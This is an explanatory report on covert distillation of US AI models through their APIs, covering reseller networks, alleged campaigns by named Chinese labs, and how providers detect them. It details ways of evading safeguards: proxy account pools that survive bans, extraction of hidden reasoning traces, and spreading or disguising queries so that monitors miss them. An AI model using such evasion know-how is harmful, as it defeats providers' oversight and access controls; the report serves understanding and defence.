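# Covert copying between AI developers, and how monitoring API traffic changes the race

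## What is covert copying through an API, and how does it resemble espionage?

In February 2026 the US developer Anthropic said it had caught a Chinese rival, MiniMax, copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax was using fraudulent accounts to send Claude questions and gather training data for its own model, and that Anthropic noticed before MiniMax released that model.

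Covert copying through an API uses distillation, which means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation is an ordinary part of building AI systems. It is covert when a developer distils a rival's model against the rival's terms and hides who is asking, or why. (Anthropic calls this "illicit" distillation and OpenAI calls it "adversarial".) Since early 2025 the leading US developers have accused a growing number of Chinese companies of covert distillation, and in 2026 the US government made the same accusation. Most of what is known about particular campaigns comes from these accusers, who stand to gain from tougher action against Chinese competitors. Some other evidence comes from Reuters reporters, who went through more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found increasingly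 sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

### How distillation through an API works

A company that sells access to its best model usually keeps the model's weights on its own machines. The weights are the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Customers instead use the model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a request, the model returns an answer, and the provider charges by the amount of text. A request together with its answer is an exchange.

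A distiller with that kind of access works in four steps:

1. **Choose prompts.** The distiller picks an ability its student lacks and writes requests that exercise it. Anthropic gave an approximate example, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One such request looks harmless. Distillers send tens of thousands of variations.
2. **Collect answers.** Software does the asking. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had staff writing code to obtain outputs in "programmatic ways", the Taipei Times reported.
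3. **Filter.** Some answers are wrong, repetitive or useless. The distiller can run the code, check the sums, or have a model grade the rest.
4. **Train.** The student's weights change so that it behaves more like the teacher.

The simplest way to do the last step is supervised fine-tuning, or training a model to reproduce example answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning raises the probability the student assigns to the teacher's tokens. Formally, it minimises −log S(y), where y is the teacher's next token and S(y) is the student's probability for it, given all the text so far.

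The idea of distillation is usually traced to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, which Toner (2026) cited in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Traditionally, as *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains, the student often learned from the teacher's whole probability distribution instead of from a single right answer. Training then minimises −Σ T(y) log S(y), summed over every possible next token, where T(y) is the teacher's probability and S(y) is the student's. If the teacher gives "storm" 60%, "flood" 30% and "fire" 10%, a developer distilling its own model sees all three numbers, while an API customer typically sees only the word "storm". But a customer who repeats the query many times will get "storm" about six times in ten and "flood" about three, and the average of −log S(y) over those answers approaches the same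 sum. The customer can therefore make up for the missing numbers by paying for more queries.

Reinforcement learning is a different method, in which the student attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. It requires tasks and a scorer instead of example answers, and a stronger model can supply both. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a rubric, and said distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for this kind of training. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argued in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that reinforcement learning is a growing part of a leader's advantage, and that distillation lets a rival extract the result.

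Distillers most want a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before its final answer. For a hard maths problem, the answer alone gives a student model one number to imitate, while the trace also shows a failed approach, a mistake corrected partway through and the check at the end. In October 2026 Anthropic called these traces the most valuable kind of data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Providers now mostly hide the trace or show a summary of it.

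Real operations combine these methods. In a February 2026 letter to a House committee, OpenAI said Chinese developers were moving beyond extracted reasoning to "multi-stage pipelines" that mix synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and preference optimisation (training a model to favour the better of two answers). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter.

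### Ordinary distillation

A developer that has built a large, expensive model will often distil it into a smaller one that costs less to run, and sell that as well. This involves no deception, because the developer owns both models. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, separates authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), partly to avoid discouraging the authorised kind.

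Distillation across company lines is common too. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and, as Sokhansanj reports, added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as benign, with developers using many tokens from a good model to process and refine data they already have. If training on a competitor's outputs were the whole offence, xAI would be guilty as well, so the case against the Chinese companies has to rest on the scale of the distillation and the efforts to disguise it.

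### Other ways to gain a rival's capabilities

A follower (a developer whose best model is behind the leader's) has several ways to catch up, and they yield quite different things.

| Route | What the follower gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published work | Ideas and methods the leader chose to disclose | The leader's data, code and unpublished tricks |
| Hiring | Know-how, including memories of what failed | The trained model, and any secrets the new staff may not lawfully bring |
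| Insiders | Whatever the person can reach: code, data, plans | Often the computing power and the team to use it |
| Stolen weights | The complete model, ready to run | The recipe for the next one |
| Covert use of the API | Examples of the model's behaviour in chosen areas | Weights, code, training methods, and much of what it did not ask about |

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief far more than any other kind of copying, because the thief gets all of the model's abilities without training anything. Leading labs therefore guard their weights closely. By 2025, OpenAI kept internal systems offline by default and gave staff access only to projects they were cleared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Such measures don't prevent copying through the API, which has to be open to the public to earn money.

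Covert copying through an API yields less than stealing a model's weights and leaves the follower more to do. The follower needs a decent model of its own to start from and the chips to train it; Anthropic says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. But the follower can keep learning from each new model the leader puts on sale, whereas stolen weights go out of date.

### Does "espionage" fit?

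People in Washington tend to group distillation with spying. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Mahmood listed it among the "attack vectors" against American AI, alongside older methods of economic theft and espionage. CyberScoop placed the US government's September 2026 warning in the context of decades of accusations about Chinese cyberattacks and insider threats.

Much of the alleged conduct resembles espionage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API credentials. It says the labs generally reached models through proxy resellers, which sell access through accounts that hide the real user. The collectors also targeted specific abilities, including coding, logical reasoning, using tools and carrying out long tasks. The Associated Press (2026) reported that US agencies said the campaigns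 went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

What a distiller takes fits the word "espionage" less well. Sokhansanj argues that a distiller does not break into the developer's systems or download weights or source code, and cannot see inside the model. He also argues that intellectual property law is hard to apply to distillation. Copyright does not apply, because an AI system cannot be an author and the parts of a model that copyright might cover, such as its code, are not passed on in its answers. Patents fit poorly, since distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law requires reasonable efforts at secrecy, and anyone with an account can see ordinary answers.

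Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the trade-secret argument would look different if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence of that. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had got around its controls and recovered reasoning traces that it withholds from customers. If Anthropic is right, part of what these companies took was secret in the plain sense of the word, and Sokhansanj's argument now covers only the ordinary answers.

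Claude is openly on sale, but not to these buyers, because Anthropic does not offer it commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. They had to get past a barrier, which makes the way they gained access the more promising legal target. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, merely breaking a website's terms generally does not count, but using false accounts to return after a provider has cut off access might. Sokhansanj wants policy to concentrate there. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions and is far more hawkish, also says computer fraud may be a more direct fit than economic espionage, because the campaigns used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. In a separate discussion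 of sanctions for trade-secret theft, it says that whether extracted outputs count as trade secrets is a novel question.

So the methods resemble espionage and most of the haul does not. A closer comparison might be a manufacturer that buys a competitor's machine under a false name, from a shop that has barred it, and takes the machine apart. (Computer Weekly raises a separate complaint, that the accusers built their own models on other people's work; Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That tells against the word "theft" more than against "espionage".)

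Monitoring matters because a distiller has to send its questions to the target's own computers, whereas a spy who photographs a document may leave no trace. A provider that works out which accounts belong together therefore has a record of what its rival wanted to learn, and when. The exception is a follower that buys other people's logged conversations with the model, which never has to send a request itself.

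### From suspicion to countermeasures

Just Security dates the first signs of suspected copying to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that appeared competitive with OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. OpenAI and Microsoft then began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained its data improperly. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek did not comment on the allegations.

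The detailed accusations came in February 2026. On the 12th OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods, and Google reported attempts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models. On the 23rd Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, none of which had replied to Fox News when it published the story. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts that by early July Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known attack of the kind.

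On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry said the American allegations had no basis in fact or law and that US companies also distil Chinese models, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026). The same month, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its Kimi K3 model's gains came from original changes in architecture, a denial reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

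On 8 September the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies called distillation itself legitimate and identified the abuse as the misuse of accounts, the use of proxies and coordinated extraction. Beijing rejected the claims the next day. Anthropic then published its own September report, which described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

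In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, mainly to protect reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimated from early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) reported that, in internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

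## How do rival developers get access, and what do they collect?

Most of the alleged campaigns reached American models through resellers that also serve ordinary Chinese programmers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and OpenAI does not open its API there, but plenty of people in China want both, and a grey market supplies them. A White House memo of April 2026 spoke of labs "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. That kind of language makes the proxies sound like something the labs built for the purpose. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that it misreads the business, because the labs are a handful of customers in a much larger trade that also serves students, professors, hobbyists and software firms. (She makes the same complaint about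 Anthropic, a bit unfairly, since Anthropic's February post did call the proxies commercial services.)

### The reseller market

A proxy reseller runs a server outside China. Chinese developers call this server a transfer station or relay. The customer's software sends requests to the server, which passes them to Claude or GPT under an account the reseller controls and sends back the answers. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The provider sees the reseller's account and server but can't directly see the customer.

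The reseller gets accounts from merchants who register them in bulk or buy them up. Specialists sell the foreign phone numbers and payment cards needed to open accounts. Stolen cards and API keys (the passwords that a customer's software uses to log in) often belong to legitimate companies or individuals, according to Anthropic's September report.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, and brokers responded by hiring real people. Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, interviewed a university student who had recruited about 20 others. Each recruit earned 30,000 rupiah, under two dollars, per completed job, and she kept 20,000 for the introduction. She didn't know who would use the accounts. One broker told Cheng that individuals bring him an account or two, while operators of proxies and account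 pools bring him batches.

Qian found that access bought this way sells for around a tenth of the official rate. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 resellers, the cheapest of which had a median discount of 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $65. Chinese developers explain such prices with a saying about getting three meals out of one fish.

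Willison (2026) lists free trials, other companies' unprotected support chatbots and stolen credit cards among the sources of cheap access. Resellers also split a $200 monthly subscription among several customers, because a flat-rate subscription buys far more use than the same money at metered API prices.

Resellers may also cheat customers by supplying a cheap model in place of the expensive one they asked for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three resellers in depth, using a method that identifies a model from the way it answers set questions. Of the 24 endpoints checked (each is one model sold by one reseller), 11 failed. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when the researchers queried it directly and about 37% through the resellers. The method is probabilistic, so a failure does not prove that a reseller swapped the model,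 but a lab that collects its training data through a reseller runs some risk of copying the wrong model.

The third way resellers can profit is by selling logs. Every request and answer passes through the reseller's server, where the reseller can save it and sell it. Several Chinese developers have said that the real profit is in the logs and that cheap access is just a way to attract customers. When Qian wrote in spring 2026, nobody had verified that resellers were systematically harvesting and selling logs, though datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin were circulating openly. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading at these services. In September, Anthropic named SenseTime as a buyer of logs.

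Several outsiders have tried to measure the market, including the security firm Team Cymru, which scanned the internet for relay servers. It confirmed 10,867 over eight days, and the count later passed 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). There may be fewer resellers than servers, since one reseller can run many. In one cluster, more than 4,000 addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays and uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not see the contents and did not claim to have found distillation. The ratio is weak evidence either way, because coding agents resend much of the conversation at every step, so a legitimate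 programmer's traffic is also mostly uploads.

Payments are similarly ambiguous. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 resellers and found that 40% took cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies launched new models. Distillers and other customers alike would want the newest model quickly, and Chainalysis (which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency) says its data cannot confirm what caused the rise.

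Smaller observations are consistent with a large and fairly open trade. Zhang and colleagues found 17 resellers' addresses in the code behind 187 academic papers, and 15 of the resellers appeared to be run by anonymous individuals. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building as saying that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

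There is good independent evidence that the market exists, but much less about what particular labs do in it. The most specific public link from outside the companies comes from the House China committee, which identified three intermediaries that offer American models to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading universities, according to The Edge Singapore (2026). An offer of access does not show that any of these organizations distilled the models.

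### Why the networks survive bans

Anthropic calls the resellers' account networks "hydra clusters", because a new account replaces each one it bans. In February, Anthropic reported that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little because each account carries so little of the traffic. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, so losing one account would cut the traffic by only about 0.03%. Each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, which is a lot for a person typing but plausible for a programmer running coding agents all day. Anthropic says Moonshot spread its traffic much more thinly, relaying almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. That averages between five and six requests per account per day, too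 few for any sensible limit on individual use to catch.

Resellers also mix a lab's requests with those of unrelated customers. While investigating biological research, Anthropic found that one suspicious account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unconnected customers. Unrelated customers help hide a lab's requests, and they also pay for the network, so it would exist even if no lab used it for distillation.

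The networks also have no obvious central part to remove. They spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that sell Claude. The first 10,867 relays that Team Cymru confirmed were on 457 hosting networks, none of which held more than about 11% of them. Qian found that very few people in the trade run the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one reseller, the account merchants and customers are still there and a replacement can be working within hours.

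Larger operations prepare for bans. The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that rival labs were renting the same infrastructure.

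Bans still make life harder for the people who depend on the market. Cheng spoke to the founder of a small image-generation company who had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts. For a while he bought a new one each time, but by November he was considering spending the money on Gemini instead.

### Ways in that need no reseller

The simplest way for rival developers to get access is to sign up openly as customers. OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times story discussed in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. This was legal because US export law did not cover such subsidiaries' use of AI services. Google's terms allow the access but ban distillation. OpenAI later suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distilling.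 Anthropic has been stricter since September 2025, when it cut off any entity more than half owned by companies based in China, wherever that entity operates.

The joint advisory also lists cloud providers and aggregators as access routes. These are legitimate services that offer many developers' models through one connection. Aggregators routinely strip out information about the user, which partly conceals a distiller who uses one. The agencies also say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, for the same reason that resellers split them.

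A lab can also buy transcripts instead of querying a model itself. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included users' conversations with Claude, bought from vendors who got them from apps and routing services that had logged their own users. MiniMax allegedly opened its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect the conversations, which seems reasonable, though MiniMax might also just want the revenue. Some of the supply may come from US firms. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee found that US firms are helping to provide the data that trains Chinese models.

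The oddest route runs through the follower's own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot took requests that customers had addressed to its Kimi models, silently sent them to Claude, and showed the customers Claude's answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected users who were running its models inside coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. (The forwarding also exposed some customers' secrets to Anthropic.)

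Forwarding gives a distiller tens of thousands of realistic prompts that it would otherwise have to invent. Customers write them for free, about the work they want a model to do. Xiaomi used a less brazen method, according to Anthropic. It answered users with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions, and later replayed them to Claude to get better answers to train on. Most of that traffic began just as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect the sessions.

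### What the labs collect

**Finished answers** are the most basic material that rival developers collect, and they use them for supervised fine-tuning. The most useful answers come from long coding sessions, which record a real engineering problem, the attempts to solve it and a result that a human accepted. This makes transcripts worth buying even though the buyer did not choose the questions.

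Rival developers also fine-tune their models on **reasoning traces** when they can get around the measures that hide them. Alibaba's campaign mainly targeted these traces, and Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

**Grades** serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. Suppose a student model writes three answers to the same question and Claude scores them 9, 6 and 3. A common method subtracts the average score from each one:

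A = r − r̄

Here r is an answer's score and r̄ is the average for the group, 6 in this case. The results are +3, 0 and −3, so training makes the first answer more likely and the third less likely, and leaves the second alone. Claude never has to show how it would have answered. A grade can be a single number, so Claude has to produce very little text, and hiding its reasoning does little to protect the grade. But the grades have to be for the student's own latest attempts, so a lab cannot buy them in a batch of old transcripts and has to keep querying the teacher during training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude as a judge in some form.

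**Generated tasks** give a model something to practise on during reinforcement learning. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and the tests that check them. Xiaomi had Claude rebuild the software environments from its users' coding sessions, so that a model could attempt the same work again. If a task has an automatic test, the model being trained can try it thousands of times without another query to Claude, and might eventually find a better solution than Claude's.

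**Cleaned data** is material a lab already holds and uses a rival's model to tidy. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June in which Zhipu passed captured reasoning traces back through Claude to clean them for training. Xiaomi used Claude to turn rambling conversations into neater examples.

Rival developers also get **help with their own research**. Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal model-building infrastructure and advance its research on model architecture. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor training runs. According to the joint advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development. This is what any software company does with a coding assistant, and it need not produce training data. It may still help a trailing lab considerably, and would continue to help even if providers made their outputs useless for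 training.

Labs combine these methods. Anthropic says that before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model, it built hacking puzzles from public data on software vulnerabilities, had another American developer's best model solve them, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the solutions. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's top publicly available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse spoiled the results.

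In the February campaign, DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks the aim was to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

### The campaigns on record

The figures below come from Anthropic's February and September reports. Anthropic attributed the campaigns itself, mainly from technical traces such as request metadata.

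| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2026 report** | | | | |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Share of about 24,000 for all three labs | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Share of the 24,000 | Coding by agents, tool use |
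| **September 2026 report** | | | | |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, answers to forwarded requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces |
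| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, cleaning, grading, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Answers to replayed user sessions |
| SenseTime | Not given | No count; bought transcripts | Not given | Users' conversations with Claude, help with training code |
| MiniMax | Not given | No count; ran a reseller | Not given | Resale customers' conversations with Claude and GPT |

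The rows cover different periods, so their totals can't be compared directly. Moonshot's total for May to July is almost twice DeepSeek's for July. But if Moonshot's covers all three months, it averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day, while DeepSeek averaged about 860,000. DeepSeek's two weeks may have been unusually busy, but nobody outside the two companies can tell. The increase from 150,000 exchanges in February to 12.1 million in September may partly reflect rapid growth, but Anthropic also had months in between to get better at finding them.

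Exchanges also vary in how much they contain, from a single grade or one small step in a long task to a full solution to a programming problem. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, most of which were used to clean data that Zhipu had already collected. Adding up the account numbers would count some accounts twice, because labs shared some of the same pools of accounts. All these figures cover only the activity that Anthropic noticed on its own service and felt able to attribute to someone.

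Other providers have published less. In a letter to Congress of 12 February, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers" (Seetharaman and Arámburo, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*). It also pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers, and traced distillation largely to China and occasionally to Russia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. Neither report includes a count of exchanges, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to either outlet. Semafor reports that the warning signs OpenAI described to Congress were users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate synthetic data in bulk. Anthropic described matching uses eleven days later.

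The same day, Google's threat-intelligence group published a report on attempts to copy Gemini, according to Just Security. The joint advisory later named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as developers that had distilled versions of Gemini. It also lists GPT models and xAI's Grok among the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled.

The advisory is the broadest official account, but some of its details are doubtful. In it, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong. They also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign mentions only Opus, a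 different line of Claude models. China rejects the whole account, and PC Gamer reported in April that its embassy called the White House's version "pure slander".

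## How can a provider tell that its answers are training a rival's model?

A provider usually can't tell from a single request. *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for testing defences against copying, assumes that a distiller's query looks the same as a legitimate one when it reaches the API. Many honest analysts would write something like the data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published. A copying campaign shows up only in the pattern across many requests. In the case Anthropic described, the requests came from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all targeted the same narrow ability.

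### Signs of a campaign

Some signs are in the wording of the requests. Alibaba's software allegedly added one fixed instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning behind it. Anthropic has built a detector for requests meant to draw out Claude's reasoning. Repetition alone is weak evidence, because any company that builds a product on the API reuses the same template. A maths tutoring app, for example, might well ask for worked steps every time. Repetition is more suspicious when the answers would be useful mainly as training data.

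Other signs appear when a provider looks at everything an account does. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the ones in the joint US advisory:

- use around the clock, with no idle periods
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once
- API use out of proportion to the subscription
- sudden changes in the information that identifies the user

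The agencies also recommend watching for individual subscriptions that are used as heavily as a whole company's. These signs mostly show that many people or machines are sharing an account, so a provider that relies on them will mainly flag ordinary resellers and some programmers who leave coding agents running overnight.

Links between accounts are stronger evidence. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It took this as a sign of load balancing, or spreading work over many accounts so that none reaches its limit. A legitimate company with several accounts does this too, but it has no reason to hide that it owns them all.

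A lab can also split its requests among Claude, GPT and Gemini, so that each provider sees only part of them. Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The US agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare such observations routinely. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working together on the problem. However, two providers may only be seeing the same reseller, in which case their matching observations would confirm who runs the accounts but give little evidence of which lab is buying.

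### Why a good detector still accuses honest customers

Because copying is rare compared with ordinary use, even an accurate detector is less reliable than it sounds. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 1 billion requests a day, of which 3 million are copying (roughly what Anthropic says Alibaba sent at its peak). Its detector catches 90% of the copying and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, which is the upper limit Anthropic gives for its own classifiers' error rate (Khilar, 2026, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*).

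The detector correctly flags 2.7 million requests. It also flags 0.1% of 997 million honest ones, or about 1 million:

2.7 million ÷ (2.7 million + 0.997 million) ≈ 73%

So more than a quarter of the flags are wrong. The error rate is much higher for a small campaign. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. If those were the only copying queries in a day of 1 billion requests, the same detector would catch 90,000 of them but also flag about a million honest requests, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

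Grouping requests by account helps a great deal, at least on paper. Suppose every account sends 20 requests a day, which makes 50 million accounts, 150,000 of them copying. The provider now acts only when the detector has flagged at least three of an account's requests. If its mistakes fall at random, the chance of this happening to an honest account is about one in a million:

(20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6) × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000011

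The threshold would flag nearly all of the copying accounts and only about 57 honest ones, so more than 99.9% of the flagged accounts would be copying.

But a detector tends to flag the same honest customers repeatedly, because their work resembles copying. In the worst case, all the false flags come from the same 0.1% of honest accounts. The provider then flags about 50,000 honest accounts along with the 150,000 copying ones, so 75% of the flagged accounts are copying, which is hardly better than before.

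Network evidence can make flagging much more accurate in the worst case, because it is a different kind of evidence. Suppose the provider also requires a link to other flagged accounts, such as a shared payment card, and that 90% of the copying accounts have one but only 1% of the wrongly flagged honest accounts do. That leaves 135,000 copying accounts and about 500 honest ones, so 99.6% of the remaining flags are correct, but the provider misses 15,000 copying accounts. The 1% is doubtful because honest customers of a reseller share its cards and servers with its other customers. If half of the wrongly flagged accounts had a link, only 84% of the remaining flags would be correct.

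### Research on query patterns

Researchers outside the companies have tried to build such detectors with public data. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, gave up on judging single requests and compared batches of 1,500. Their method turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests about similar things get similar numbers, and then measures how far a new batch differs from past honest traffic:

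MMD² = S(past, past) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(past, new)

S is the average similarity between requests in the two batches, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the new batch looks like the old traffic, the three terms roughly cancel. If the new batch concentrates on something unusual, its requests resemble each other more than they resemble past requests, and the score rises. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of legitimate traffic with each other, so it doesn't need examples of copying.

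Across 14 pairings of copying and normal traffic, the test raised a false alarm on 0.3% of batches of normal traffic. It caught every batch that was all copying, 93.7% of batches in which 10% of requests were copying, and 59% of batches in which 5% were. In the illustration above, copying made up only 0.3% of all traffic, so a provider would have to run the test on smaller groups of accounts that it already had some reason to group together.

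The false alarm rate may also be lower than it would be in practice, because the honest test batches came from the same collections as the honest reference traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran a version of the test on a public log of real ChatGPT conversations, where people's interests change from week to week. The test raised false alarms in 11.6% of periods, against a target of 1%.

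Khilar's own detectors look for groups of accounts. In the experiments, 50 accounts secretly worked together and sent about 1,640 requests a week between them, with each account no busier than a typical user. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught essentially none of this. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes the same weakness in defences that watch each user separately. The best detector instead asked whether many accounts departed from normal use in the same direction, even if each departed only slightly. Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of the log, with these results:

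| What the accounts sent | Weeks with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Maths problems from a public dataset | 100% |
| The same problems mixed half and half with ordinary requests | 57% |
| Requests chosen to resemble ordinary use as closely as possible | 4% |
| A maths test from ten accounts of an honest evaluation team | 100% |
| A maths test from three such accounts | 34% |

The false alarm rate was 1.9%, not counting the evaluation teams. Those teams are a problem for the monitor because a customer who runs a standard test on a model looks just like a distiller. Khilar concludes that the monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, not copying itself.

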